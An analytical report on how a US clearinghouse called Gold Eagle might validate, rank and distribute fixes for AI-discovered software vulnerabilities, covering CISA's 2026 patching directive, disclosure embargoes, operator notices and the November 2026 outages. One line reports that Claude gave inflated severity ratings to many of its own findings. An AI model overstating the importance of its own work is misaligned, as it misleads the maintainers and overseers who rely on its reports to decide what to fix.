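Chainguard's Dan Lorenc told Cybersecurity Dive in August that the concern about validation was "probably a bit outdated." According to the article, organizations had become much better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense as they refined their use of Mythos and similar models. Katie Moussouris saw more value in checking, and said a clearinghouse that validated and deduplicated findings before they reached maintainers would "convert AI noise into defensive signal."

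For large, well-run scanning programs, the data mostly support Lorenc. If only about 6% of reports are false, the automated check in the example above could do more harm than good. Out of 1,000 reports, it would reject 57 of the 60 false ones but also 94 of the 940 true ones. If nobody else had reported those 94 flaws, Gold Eagle would miss them all. At these error rates, the check rejects more false reports than true ones only when more than about 10% of reports are false.

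Checking every finding first also delays real fixes. Of the findings that outside firms had confirmed for Anthropic by November, fewer than a third (1,862) had gone on to maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates or bugs that maintainers would probably not fix, but others were waiting in the company's reporting backlog. Anthropic's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* says the company aims to provide human-reviewed reports, but it sent 3,225 findings without the outside check, some because maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings.

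But Gold Eagle may not receive reports of that quality. In May, Anthropic wrote that maintainers faced a "deluge of low-quality, AI-generated bug reports" from other sources. Several maintainers said they were severely short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Neither Anthropic nor Lorenc gave a false-report rate for submissions from the wider public, so it is hard to know how much the problem has eased.

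Moussouris's point about duplicates is better supported. Better models don't stop two teams from reporting the same bug, and Anthropic's November correction shows that even a program with a high confirmation rate can send maintainers many duplicates. Maintainers still have to read each duplicate, even when all the reports are accurate.

Gold Eagle could therefore check every batch for duplicates but validate findings more or less strictly depending on who submitted them. If nearly all of a company's last 500 findings were real, Gold Eagle might only spot-check its new ones, while an unknown submitter would have to supply a test that Gold Eagle could reproduce. Maintainers could also choose to receive findings immediately or after a human review, since a project with paid security staff may want them right away and a lone volunteer may prefer to wait.

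## Deciding what to fix first

Gold Eagle has to rank vulnerabilities because, even after it removes false reports and duplicates, more will remain than maintainers and operators can fix quickly. Two weeks after the July launch, K&L Gates noted that the administration had not released guidance on how it would rank them.

Later guidance added little detail about ranking. CISA's August description of the Gold Eagle software didn't list ranking among its tasks. Ranking may happen in VINCE instead, since National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross included "prioritization" among that platform's functions, according to The Record. In September, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* described deciding which findings need immediate action as part of Gold Eagle's mission. It also quoted CISA's advice that organizations should "automate prioritization wherever possible," but gave no formula or criteria.

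Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, called for "ruthless prioritization" at the Black Hat security conference in August. This means leaving some real flaws unfixed for months so that staff can deal with the dangerous ones. CISA had already set such rules for federal agencies in June. Those rules, and the older method behind them, are the best available clues to how Gold Eagle might rank findings.

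### Decision trees

CERT/CC and CISA use a method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). An analyst answers a few multiple-choice questions about a flaw, and each combination of answers leads to a recommended action instead of a score. CISA wrote its own SSVC guide for governments at every level and operators of critical infrastructure.

Nucleus Security's *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04* lists the inputs:

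- Exploitation: whether attackers are using the flaw, someone has published a working demonstration, or neither.
- Automation: whether an attacker could automate the attack and repeat it against many targets.
- Technical impact: whether the attacker would gain partial or total control.
- Mission and well-being: whether an attack would do low, medium or high harm to the organization's essential work and to the public.

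CISA's version has four outcomes. "Track" means fixing the flaw in the normal update cycle, and "Track*" means the same with closer monitoring. "Attend" calls for a faster fix and a supervisor's attention. "Act" means the organization's leaders should get involved and staff should fix the flaw as soon as possible.

The method is "stakeholder-specific" because people with different jobs have different decisions to make. A coordinator decides whether to decline a case, monitor it or coordinate it, based on conditions such as how many vendors the flaw affects. An operator decides how soon to patch, based mostly on its own systems.

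These decisions can differ for the same flaw. If a minor flaw affects 40 vendors, a coordinator may take the case because the vendors need to agree on a publication date, while a hospital can safely wait for its next update. The coordinator can decline a dangerous flaw that affects only one responsive vendor, even though the hospital should patch it right away. Because a coordinator decides whether to open a VINCE case for a Gold Eagle report, an operator shouldn't treat the existence of a case as a measure of urgency.

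### CISA's 2026 directive

On June 10, 2026, CISA issued a Binding Operational Directive, a compulsory order to federal agencies, on how quickly they must fix flaws. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases the deadline on four questions. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* defines the answers:

- Is the vulnerable system publicly exposed? The answer is yes if untrusted people, or people who haven't logged in, can reach it over a public network such as the internet.
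- Is the flaw in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, a list of flaws that attackers have used?
- Can an attacker reliably automate the whole attack, from finding targets to exploiting them?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the software, or access to all the information on the system? If not, the impact is partial.

The deadlines for the 16 possible combinations are listed below. "Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild of the system, and "check" means staff must also look for signs that an attacker has already broken in.

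| Flaw and system | Partial control, not automatable | Partial control, automatable | Total control, not automatable | Total control, automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in KEV, not exposed | Next upgrade | 60 days | Next upgrade | 60 days |
| Not in KEV, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| In KEV, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and check |
| In KEV, exposed | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days and check | 3 days and check |

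A flaw that meets any three of the four criteria gets the three-day deadline. Known exploitation alone shortens the deadline to 14 days, while the potential for total control alone doesn't change it.

CISA publishes its assessments of exploitation, automation and impact for every CVE number, so an agency mainly has to work out which of its systems are exposed. The deadlines also change as these facts change. For example, Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes that an agency can change its deadline by taking a system off the internet.

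The check for intruders is necessary because a patch generally doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside. The deadlines in CISA's guidance for these cases run from when a flaw enters the KEV catalog. Agencies have two hours to decide whether they need to investigate. They then save evidence from the computer's memory, which disappears when the machine is switched off, and apply critical patches within 24 hours. They finish a report on their findings within 72 hours.

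The directive binds federal civilian agencies but excludes national security systems and certain systems that the Department of War and the intelligence agencies operate. According to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, agencies have until December 7, 2026 to adopt the deadlines.

### One flaw in several places

The invented Marlow Image Library shows how much the answers matter. Suppose its flaw is now public and has a CVE number, but CISA has no reports of attacks yet. A federal health agency's website lets anyone upload a photo, and Marlow opens each one automatically. An attacker could write a program that finds such sites, uploads a malicious image and takes over their servers.

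The agency also uses Marlow in an X-ray viewer on an internal network. The table shows each system's deadline and how it would change if the facts were different.

| Situation | In KEV | Exposed | Automatable | Control | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public upload site | No | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days |
| Internal X-ray viewer | No | No | Yes | Total | 60 days |
| Upload site, if a person has to open each image | No | Yes | No | Total | 14 days |
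| Upload site, after attacks begin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days and check |
| Internal X-ray viewer, after attacks begin | Yes | No | Yes | Total | 3 days and check |

Changing only the exposure moves the deadline from three days to 60. If the agency can't patch the upload site in time, it could move the site to the internal network and gain 57 days. But if CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalog, internal systems would have a three-day deadline too.

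CISA publishes one answer for each CVE number on whether an attack can be automated, but for a flaw in a library, the true answer depends on the program that contains the library. An attack on the upload site works without anyone doing anything, while in the X-ray viewer a member of staff might have to open the malicious image, so the attacker couldn't automate every step. If the agency used its own answer for the viewer, the deadline would move from 60 days to the next upgrade.

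### Severity scores, exploitation forecasts and known attacks

Minimus' *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04* notes that the directive's decision tree doesn't use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the best-known measure of a flaw. CVSS produces the 0-to-10 severity scores in most CVE records. The basic score reflects how an attacker reaches the flaw, whether they need a password or a victim's help, and how much damage they could do to the system and its data, but not how likely an attack is.

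The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) fills part of that gap. It estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a published flaw in the next 30 days. A statistical model makes the estimate each day by comparing the flaw with earlier ones on details such as the vendor and whether attack code is public.

CISA started the KEV catalog in 2021, and it had more than 1,600 entries by July 2026, according to Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs in Infosecurity Magazine. The catalog is useful for deciding what to patch first because it covers only a tiny share of all CVE records.

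| Measure | What it shows | When it becomes available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS | How bad an attack could be | When someone scores the flaw | Doesn't show whether an attack is likely |
| EPSS | The chance of attack within 30 days | After publication | Doesn't measure damage or account for a particular operator's systems |
| KEV | That attacks have happened | After CISA confirms exploitation | Too late for the first victims |

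As an invented example, suppose an operator has two unpatched flaws. Flaw A has a severity score of 9.8 and a 0.2% chance of being attacked in the next month, while flaw B scores 7.2 and has a 30% chance. An operator who sorts by severity will fix A first, although B is 150 times as likely to be attacked. Even if an attack through B would do only a tenth as much harm as one through A, B's expected harm would be 15 times as high.

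Severity ratings also put too many flaws in the top categories. About half of the CVE records that Epoch AI counted for October 2026 were rated high or critical. Other flaws have no rating. ITPro's *Security experts claim the CVE Program isn’t up to scratch anymore* reports that the security company Sonatype found no severity scores for 64% of 1,552 open-source flaws disclosed in 2025.

CISA has moved away from severity in its own publications too. In September, it announced the end of its weekly list of new flaws and their scores, which had run since 2004 (Geller, 2026, *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach*). The agency described this as part of a shift to "a modern, risk‑based approach."

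### Ranking flaws before publication

Most of this information doesn't exist when a new AI finding reaches Gold Eagle. An unpublished flaw has no EPSS forecast and usually no record of attacks. It isn't in the KEV catalog, which requires a CVE number, and CISA hasn't yet published answers about automation and impact. Gold Eagle could still use the directive's decision tree, but almost none of the findings would be in KEV, and only one of the eight remaining combinations of answers leads to a three-day deadline.

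A program that waited for evidence of attacks would often act too late. Geller reports that hackers can use AI to write attack code for new flaws within minutes. The security company Mandiant said in March that patches came an average of seven days after exploits.

Gold Eagle has to judge an unpublished flaw by how many systems it reaches, what an attacker would gain, how easy the attack is and where people use the software. Suppose it has three new findings and enough staff to start on one today. (All the figures are invented.)

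| | Marlow Image Library | Water-pump controller | Desktop drawing program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that use it | 400,000 | 300 | 5,000,000 |
| Systems exposed to the internet | 20,000 | 60 | None |
| Attacker's control | Total | Total | Partial |
| What the attack requires | Uploading an image | Sending a network message | Persuading someone to open a file |
| Typical use | Websites and X-ray viewers | Town water supplies | Home and office drawings |

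The drawing program has the most users, but its flaw is the least urgent. The choice between Marlow and the pump controller is harder. Marlow has more than 300 times as many exposed systems, but if each exposed controller serves a town of 10,000 people, an attacker could cut off water to 600,000 people. Staff might reasonably start with either one, depending on how well the websites and hospitals could cope with an attack and whether the towns can run their pumps by hand.

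The directive's tree doesn't settle this choice, because it would give exposed copies of Marlow and the pump controller the same three-day deadline. It replaced the older tree's question about mission and well-being with one about exposure, which makes the deadlines easier to apply consistently across federal agencies but removes the question most relevant to a critical infrastructure program. Gold Eagle would do better to keep both questions.

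AI can provide some of the missing evidence about how easy a flaw is to attack. If a widely available model can turn a flaw into a working attack in an hour with little help, staff should assume that attackers can too. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that the flaw is hard to attack, since a better model or a skilled person might succeed.

Staff should also rank a flaw again when the maintainer releases a patch, because the patch can reveal the flaw to attackers. The first ranking helps the maintainer decide what to work on, and the new one helps operators decide which patches to install.

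### What intelligence agencies and operators know

The government may know which flaws attackers would want before any attack becomes public. The experts Geller interviewed in August saw this as an advantage for Gold Eagle, because officials know about foreign governments' plans for spying and sabotage and about the industries criminal gangs are targeting. If an intelligence agency learned that a foreign group was studying a certain brand of pump controller, Gold Eagle could move flaws in that controller up the list.

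But the ranking could reveal secrets. If the government told every water utility to fix an obscure flaw, the foreign group might realize that someone was watching it. An agency could reduce this risk by including the flaw in a longer list of urgent fixes without explaining why. The utilities would then have to trust a ranking they couldn't check, and some might delay the patch because the public evidence looked weak.

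Operators know how they use the software. A vendor may know that it sold 300 pump controllers but not that 60 of them are reachable from the internet, or that one town has no backup system. Utilities could provide this information in a short survey, perhaps through WaterISAC, and Gold Eagle wouldn't need to name individual sites in anything it publishes. A detailed list of weak points would help an attacker, so Gold Eagle should collect only information that would change a decision about what to fix first. Officials haven't said whether the program uses intelligence or operators' records to rank vulnerabilities.

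### What the directive means for private operators

Private hospitals, banks and utilities don't have to follow the directive simply because they run critical infrastructure, but CISA recommends the approach to them. CISA (2026) offered it to "any organization" that wants better security, and AFCEA reports that the agency strongly encouraged operators of critical infrastructure to adopt it. WaterISAC shared the news with water utilities in *CISA Updates Vulnerability Prioritization Amid Accelerating Threat Landscape (BOD 26-04)*.

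The directive doesn't apply directly to federal contractors, but it tells agencies to review their contracts, so contractors that run federal systems may face its deadlines under new contract terms. Cloud providers in FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for federal use, must adopt matching rules by December 7 (FedRAMP, 2026).

Wiley Rein's alert calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and warns that people may mistake them for a schedule every organization should follow. A hospital can't always restart a scanner within three days, and a hurried patch may do more harm than a short delay. Private operators can still use the table to rank flaws. A hospital could fix the three-day group first and set its own deadlines based on what its equipment allows. If it chooses a slower schedule, it should write down why, since a regulator or a plaintiff might later point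 to the federal deadlines.

The alert also identifies two gaps in CISA's guidance, both of which matter for AI findings. The guidance doesn't cover flaws that attackers are using but CISA hasn't yet added to the KEV catalog, or flaws that have no patch. If a hospital sees an attack through an unlisted flaw, it should answer the KEV question as if CISA had listed it. If a flaw has no patch, the hospital can disconnect the system or block the attack another way.

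### Too many urgent flaws

A highest-risk category is useful only if few vulnerabilities fall into it. In its first test, CISA analyzed one agency's systems and found that only 1% of the vulnerabilities belonged in that category, while most patches could wait for the next upgrade, according to ABA Banking Journal's *With AI threats, CISA offers agencies guidelines for patching software vulnerabilities* (2026).

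Tenable, which sells software for managing vulnerabilities, is less optimistic. It expects checks for intruders to become routine because most exploited flaws give attackers total control. This is compatible with CISA's result, since exploited flaws are a small share of all flaws. But one agency's result may not apply to other agencies, especially those with many public websites.

Even if the urgent share stays at 1%, a growing total can produce more urgent flaws than staff can fix. In an invented example, a hospital can make 10 urgent fixes a week. If it learns of 500 new flaws a week, five are urgent and the staff can keep up. If the total quadruples, 20 are urgent each week, and 100 will be overdue after 10 weeks. The directive's tree gives all 100 the same priority, so the staff need another way to choose among them, such as EPSS or the likely harm to patients.

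Inflated ratings, such as those Claude gave many of its own findings, make this worse. Human reviewers also have an incentive to rate flaws too high, because people will blame them for missing a dangerous flaw but rarely for wasting someone's time. Gold Eagle could limit inflated ratings by regularly comparing its top-ranked flaws with the ones attackers later exploited.

Krell told Infosecurity Magazine that federal agencies were already missing KEV deadlines. The earlier directive on those flaws required agencies to report their progress but didn't penalize them for being late, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Better ranking can limit the delays to less dangerous flaws, but it can't supply the staff to fix them.

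### Minor flaws that combine

Ranking flaws one at a time can hide an attack that uses several of them. Suppose a federal clinic's public booking site has a flaw that leaks staff passwords. Attackers can automate the theft but gain only partial control, so the clinic has 14 days to fix the flaw. A second flaw, on an internal server that holds patient records, lets anyone with a staff password take total control. The server isn't exposed, and attackers can't automate the attack without first getting a password, so the fix can wait for the next upgrade.

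Together, these flaws let a stranger on the internet take over the patient records. If the clinic treated them as one exposed, automatable flaw that gives total control, it would have three days to fix them. It could also stop the attack by fixing only the booking site, as long as it changed the stolen passwords and had no other leaks.

ComplianceHub.Wiki describes CVE-2015-3246, a flaw in a Linux library that manages user accounts. Attackers can use it only after they have got into the computer, and flaws of this kind often serve as the second step in an attack. When CISA dealt with a group of old flaws in August 2026, it gave agencies two weeks to fix this one. That is reasonable for the flaw by itself, but too slow if the computer has another unpatched flaw that lets attackers in.

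Gold Eagle could miss chains, which are attacks that combine flaws, because its staff need to separate flaws to send each maintainer the right report. The link between two flaws may be lost when they do. If an AI model finds a chain across two products, Gold Eagle should open two cases, connect them with a note, and rank both by what the full attack can do. Chains that depend on how one clinic set up its network are harder to catch, because only the clinic can see them.

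### Not knowing where the software runs

An operator can't rank a flaw in software it doesn't know it has. The clinic may keep a careful list of its programs without knowing that the booking site contains Marlow. When the warning about Marlow arrives, the staff will search their list, find no match and set no deadline for fixing the flaw.

CISA's directive addresses only part of this problem. It requires agencies to identify and label every system reachable from outside, and to confirm their lists of internet addresses each quarter. An agency should then know that the booking site is exposed, but not which libraries it contains.

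Vendors have to supply much of that information, as Washington Technology's *CISA Issues vulnerability-management tools dependent on industry action* (2022) noted when CISA released its earlier guidance on ranking. A vendor can publish a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a product, and a machine-readable notice of whether a particular flaw affects it. Without the notice, the operator might rush to patch a product that contains Marlow but isn't at risk because it never uses the faulty function.

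Gold Eagle could build a rough map from public lists of open-source dependencies and from vendors' replies in disclosure cases. The map would still miss old products, private software and renamed copies of Marlow. When nobody knows whether a system is exposed, it is safer to assume that it is, but doing this for every unknown system would soon fill the three-day category. It would be more practical to assume exposure only for flaws that attackers could exploit automatically and use to gain total control, and to give the operator a day to check whether the system is exposed.

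## Getting fixes to infrastructure operators

Suppose Gold Eagle decides to start with the flaw in the invented water-pump controller, which we'll call the Tarnbrook P2. The manufacturer has sold one to each of 300 small utilities. Anyone who can send a P2 a certain network message can stop its pump, though nobody has reported an attack yet. *White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that when Gold Eagle launched, analysts were already asking whether it could get flaws like this fixed, rather than whether it could find more.

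### Writing and testing the patch

A coordinator first contacts Tarnbrook privately. CISA's July guidance for software vendors, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), suggests acknowledging reports within a set time, such as two to three business days. It also advises vendors to keep these reports out of ordinary customer support, where staff might overlook one or reveal it by accident.

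Tarnbrook's engineers then reproduce the fault and write a fix. The agencies recommend letting the researcher check the fix. They also recommend looking for the same type of mistake elsewhere in the product. If the P2 accepts a "stop" command without a password, it may accept a "change pressure" command without one too, and fixing both at once saves every utility a second update. The engineers must also test that pumps still start, alarms still sound and older models still work. The agencies want vendors to release urgent fixes outside their normal schedule if necessary.

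A fix to the invented Marlow Image Library also has to go into the X-ray viewers and other products that contain the library. The makers of those products need the patch before it is made public, or their customers will have to wait for updates while attackers study it.

The senior official at the July launch told The Record that government and industry engineers would fix flaws "in a way that mitigates risk for industry absorbing them." The official apparently knew that patches can cause damage, but didn't explain how the engineers would prevent it. For a commercial product like the P2, the engineers probably can't write the patch, because only the vendor has the source code and can approve an official update. They could do more for open-source projects, where anyone can propose a fix.

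Cybersecurity Dive suggests that Gold Eagle could also tell users about patches that other users have written for old, unsupported software. Someone would have to test these patches first, since the original developers no longer do.

### How long to keep a flaw private

Security researchers call the private period before publication an embargo. CERT/CC's traditional default is 45 days, and Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws, popularized a 90-day limit. Finders and vendors can agree to change either. In the July guidance, the agencies let each vendor set a fixed period, a minimum or maximum, or a starting point for negotiation. Officials haven't published a default for Gold Eagle.

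A longer embargo gives Tarnbrook more time to test, but someone else may find the flaw in the meantime. CISA and its partners also warn that an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak. Operators would like early notice so that they can schedule staff and plan a pump stop, but telling more of them raises the risk of a leak.

The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of utilities warned. If each utility independently has a 1% chance of leaking a warning (an invented figure), the risk is about 10% when 10 utilities are told and 95% when all 300 are.

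Officials haven't publicly described a finished version of the leak-resistant distribution system they were building in July. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross listed "secure sharing" as one of VINCE's functions. Passwords and encryption keep outsiders from reading a warning, but they can't stop a recipient from repeating it. A safer system would also limit what each person learns. Tarnbrook needs the full technical report, while a utility may only need to know to block one type of network traffic and keep Tuesday free for an update. A curious reader can still work out from those instructions which product to examine, so the warning should go out only shortly before the patch.

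Sometimes a flaw becomes public before the embargo ends. In November, an independent researcher published attack code for flaws in software from N-able, whose platform lets IT companies manage their customers' computers remotely. N-able briefly disabled access to the platform and issued an urgent fix (Jones, 2026, *N-able issues hotfix after researcher dumps PoCs in disclosure spat*). A coordinator should therefore draft an emergency notice early in the embargo, even if it expects to have another month.

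When the patch is ready, the vendor should release it with a public explanation. Some vendors instead make a "silent fix," which leaves the flaw out of the release notes. The agencies advise against this. Attackers can still find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions, and operators who don't know why an update matters are less likely to install it. In open-source projects, attackers can also see a fix as soon as it is added to the public code. If Marlow's maintainers add one a week before the release, attackers get a week's head start.

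### How quickly attackers use flaws

Mandiant found that patches lag exploits by an average of seven days. Analysts often express this as a "time to exploitation" of minus seven days. They count the days from a patch's release to the first known attack, so an attack before the patch has a negative number.

Suppose attackers exploit five flaws, with the first attacks coming 60 days before the patch, 10 days before it, on the same day, 5 days after it and 30 days after it. The average is minus seven days:

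(−60 − 10 + 0 + 5 + 30) / 5 = −7

One early attack accounts for most of this result. An operator who patched within four days would still have been in time for two of the five flaws. Attackers used two others before the patch was available, so faster patching could not have prevented the first attacks, and operators needed a warning and a temporary way to protect themselves.

An average like this also leaves out flaws that attackers never use. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026, of which 1,363 (about 1.4%) had known attacks, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). The true share is probably higher, because some attacks go unnoticed and others haven't happened yet, but most flaws don't need an emergency response.

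### The Citrix weekend

In September 2026, attackers exploited two flaws in NetScaler before Citrix released a patch. NetScaler devices manage traffic to an organization's applications and let employees connect from outside, so operators often can't disconnect them from the internet without locking out remote staff.

The earliest known attack was a failed attempt on Thursday, September 24, to break into a device that the security company GreyNoise was using to watch for attacks. Rumors of attacks then spread for nearly two days before Citrix confirmed them on Sunday, according to *Citrix patches actively exploited NetScaler zero-days after a weekend of unofficial warnings* (Kapko, 2026). Citrix released patches for the two exploited flaws and six others that day. The attempt GreyNoise detected came three days before the patches, though researchers suspected that attacks had begun earlier.

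Both flaws let attackers run their own commands on a device, and one affected every NetScaler in its default setup. Palo Alto Networks counted more than 50,000 potentially vulnerable devices on the internet that Sunday. CISA issued an alert and added both flaws to its KEV catalog only after Citrix confirmed the attacks.

Ben Harris, who runs the security company watchTowr, said Citrix could have warned customers and told them how to defend themselves without revealing technical details. This seems right, because vendors usually stay silent to keep attackers from learning about a flaw, and some attackers already knew about these flaws.

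Kapko describes emergency response teams, insurers and researchers warning their own contacts during the weekend. A large bank probably heard these warnings, while a rural hospital with no security staff probably didn't. Gold Eagle could help if it quickly checked the evidence and sent everyone a short warning. But it would sometimes have to act before the vendor confirmed the problem, and a false alarm could lead hospitals to disconnect working systems.

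Operators had little time to recover. *CISA calls on Citrix NetScaler customers to patch as new flaws disclosed* (Jones, 2026) reported that Citrix customers had another critical NetScaler flaw to deal with by October 12.

### What a useful notice contains

An operator who receives a notice first has to work out whether it applies to their equipment, so the notice should list the affected versions and how to find them. It should then give the fix, a temporary measure for anyone who can't install it yet, and how urgent the fix is. Many notices leave out the risk of making the change, which an operator needs to know before restarting equipment that people depend on.

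Here is an example for the invented P2 controller:

| Part of the notice | Text |
|---|---|
| Affected versions | Tarnbrook P2 pump controller, firmware 3.0 to 3.6. The older P1 does not have this flaw. |
| How to find them | Open "About" on the controller's front panel. Some pump builders sell the P2 under their own name, so also look for "TB-P2" on the label. |
| What could happen | Anyone who can reach the controller over a network can stop the pump without a password. |
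| Urgency | No known attacks as of March 3. If the controller is reachable from the internet, use the temporary measure today. Otherwise, install the fix within 60 days. |
| Temporary measure | Block port 4120 at the firewall. The pump will keep running, but staff won't be able to change its settings remotely. |
| Fix | Install firmware 3.7 from Tarnbrook's support page. |
| Risk of the change | The pump stops for about 10 minutes. In testing, 2 of 40 controllers lost their pressure settings. Write the settings down first, and have someone on site who can run the pump by hand. |
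| If the update fails | Reinstall version 3.6, keep port 4120 blocked and call Tarnbrook. |

A utility with no technician available that day can still ask whoever manages its firewall to block the port. A manager could use the last two rows to choose a quiet time of day and decide whom to send.

In the July guidance, CISA and its partners ask vendors to publish advisories where customers can read them without logging in or paying. They also recommend a machine-readable version in the Common Security Advisory Framework format. A small utility may not have an equipment list for its software to check against the advisory, so it also needs the plain-language version.

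### Confirming that operators installed the fix

Tarnbrook can count downloads, but a utility may download an update and never install it. Some patches also take effect only after a restart. The best evidence comes from checking that the controller shows the new version and no longer acts on the dangerous message. A technician should send that message only when it's safe for the pump to stop.

Outsiders can scan the internet for exposed controllers that still run the old version, much as Palo Alto Networks counted NetScaler devices. Scans can't see controllers on private networks, so Gold Eagle would have to ask the utilities or their sector center about those, and the utilities don't have to answer. Even a partial count would help. If 55 of the 60 exposed controllers had the fix after a week, staff could phone the utilities running the other five instead of sending another warning to all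 300.

### Why operators can't simply patch faster

Updates need testing, which takes time, because they can break other software. Yuval Itzchakov, whose company sells security testing, told Reuters (in a story carried by The Straits Times) that emergency patches often change basic components that everything else depends on, and go into important systems within hours without full testing. AI can worsen this problem. In *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), Amit Shah, who runs InstaLILY AI, says that a person approving a patch may see an AI tool's recommendation but not the systems the patch will affect.

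A hospital can test a patch on a spare computer but may not have a spare scanner to test one on. A water utility can stop a pump to patch it only when demand is low and another pump can take over. These maintenance windows may come once a month, or once a year for equipment that runs continuously.

Industrial equipment also lasts much longer than office computers. A controller may be 20 years old, and its maker may have stopped writing updates or gone out of business. Even when an update exists, the operator may need the manufacturer's approval to install it without losing support. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, a December post on the *AI Attacks on OT* page of the consultancy Ampyx Cyber's site, argues that owners of equipment that can't be patched within a three-day deadline should concentrate on reducing its internet exposure, because they can control how quickly they do that.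 This makes sense for the P2, although blocking a port won't stop an attacker who is already in the utility's network.

Hidden components cause further delays, since a utility may have bought a complete pumping station without learning that it contains a P2.

Infrastructure operators vary widely in how many people they have to work on vulnerabilities. Bank of America had 3,000 employees working on flaws found with Anthropic's Mythos model and hired 1,000 contractors, according to a CNBC report that Forlini cites. A small utility may have one person who looks after its computers, and that person may also have other duties.

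### A utility with 40 notices and room for 10 changes

Suppose a water utility receives 40 notices in a month but can safely make only 10 changes to its systems. (All the numbers are invented.) If its only IT employee spends half an hour on each notice, reading them takes 20 hours, or half a working week. The table shows how reviewing the notices shortens the list.

| Step | Notices that still apply | Changes needed |
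|---|---|---|
| All notices | 40 | 40 |
| Remove products the utility doesn't own | 28 | 28 |
| Remove versions without the flaw | 22 | 22 |
| Combine fixes that come in the same update | 22 | 17 |

Five of the 17 changes are updates to pump controllers, which have to wait for the next planned pump stop in three months. One firewall change can block outside access to the controllers until then. That leaves room for nine of the other 12 updates this month, which the employee chooses by exposure, known attacks and possible harm to the water supply.

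If the next two months bring the same mix of notices, all 10 monthly changes can go to other systems because the firewall change already protects the pumps. But 12 new updates arrive each month, so the backlog grows from three to five, then to seven. If the number of notices doubled, 24 of these updates would arrive each month and the backlog would grow by 14.

Better notices could save the employee much of the 20 hours, but they wouldn't create more maintenance windows. The utility would need more staff or spare equipment, or fewer systems to maintain. It could also ask vendors to combine more fixes into each update, as long as they didn't delay urgent fixes to do so.

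### Help for small operators

The executive order directed CISA to make security tools easier for small operators to get, but tools alone may not help much. A scanner that finds 200 flaws gives a small utility's only IT employee more work unless someone also explains which flaws matter and helps fix them.

Dan Lorenc of Chainguard told Cybersecurity Dive that the government has an important role in telling people about a vulnerability and "what action they can take." The advice for the smallest operators should probably be a single instruction, with a phone number for anyone who gets stuck. CISA has long offered operators free scans of their internet-facing systems, which a utility could use to check whether the P2 notice applies to it.

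Testing is easier to share. If 50 utilities use the same pump and controller, one of them could test the update with the vendor's help and report any problems through WaterISAC. The other 49 would still need to check their own settings but wouldn't have to repeat the whole test.

Many small organizations leave patching to an outside company. A community bank typically rents its main banking software from a large supplier, so Gold Eagle could protect hundreds of banks by helping that supplier. A rural hospital may use an IT company that manages its computers remotely. Relying on one tool is efficient but dangerous, as the N-able case shows. A flaw in the management software could expose many clients at once, and while the software is off, the IT company may have no quick way to send them patches.

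### The November 2026 outages

Several major computer systems failed within a week in November 2026, and some officials and lawmakers blamed hurried patching of flaws found with AI. The evidence for this is reasonably good for some failures and weak for others.

Microsoft's email and office services failed first. The outage began on November 12 and lasted almost 24 hours, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. The next afternoon, communications problems spread across 17 of the 22 Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) centers that control high-altitude and long-distance traffic. The government stopped departures nationwide until 8:15 p.m. Eastern, according to Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026). Airlines canceled nearly 10,000 flights during the stop and its aftermath.

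On November 16, a fault at JPMorgan Chase delayed transactions for its customers and for people at other banks trying to exchange money with them (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026, *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*). The NSA's classified network also went down, and Apple had trouble with iCloud and Apple Pay.

Bank executives and the NSA privately told members of Congress that rushed fixes for AI-found flaws had overwhelmed their systems, according to three unnamed people who spoke to The Washington Sun (Stanciuc, 2026, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*). A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, also linked botched patches to the NSA and bank outages. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, blamed real-time AI cybersecurity patching for recent banking glitches, according to a November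 24 report (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*).

Administration officials were more cautious in public. At a House hearing on November 18, they repeatedly mentioned patching but didn't say that AI had found the flaws, according to *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* (Starks, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called the incidents unrelated. He and other officials said they had no evidence that cyberattacks caused the outages or that attackers were exploiting the time needed to patch.

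Patching had increased. Microsoft fixed about 1,400 flaws in its October update, compared with about 170 a year earlier. But this increase doesn't show that a patch caused any particular outage, and the two best-documented failures appear to have had other causes.

In its final report, Microsoft (2026) blamed a hidden defect in a Windows configuration used by its email service. The servers failed when planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved onto them, and North American demand was at its peak. The defect dated from July, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026). The maintenance may have included patching, but a four-month-old defect is different from a patch that breaks a system on installation.

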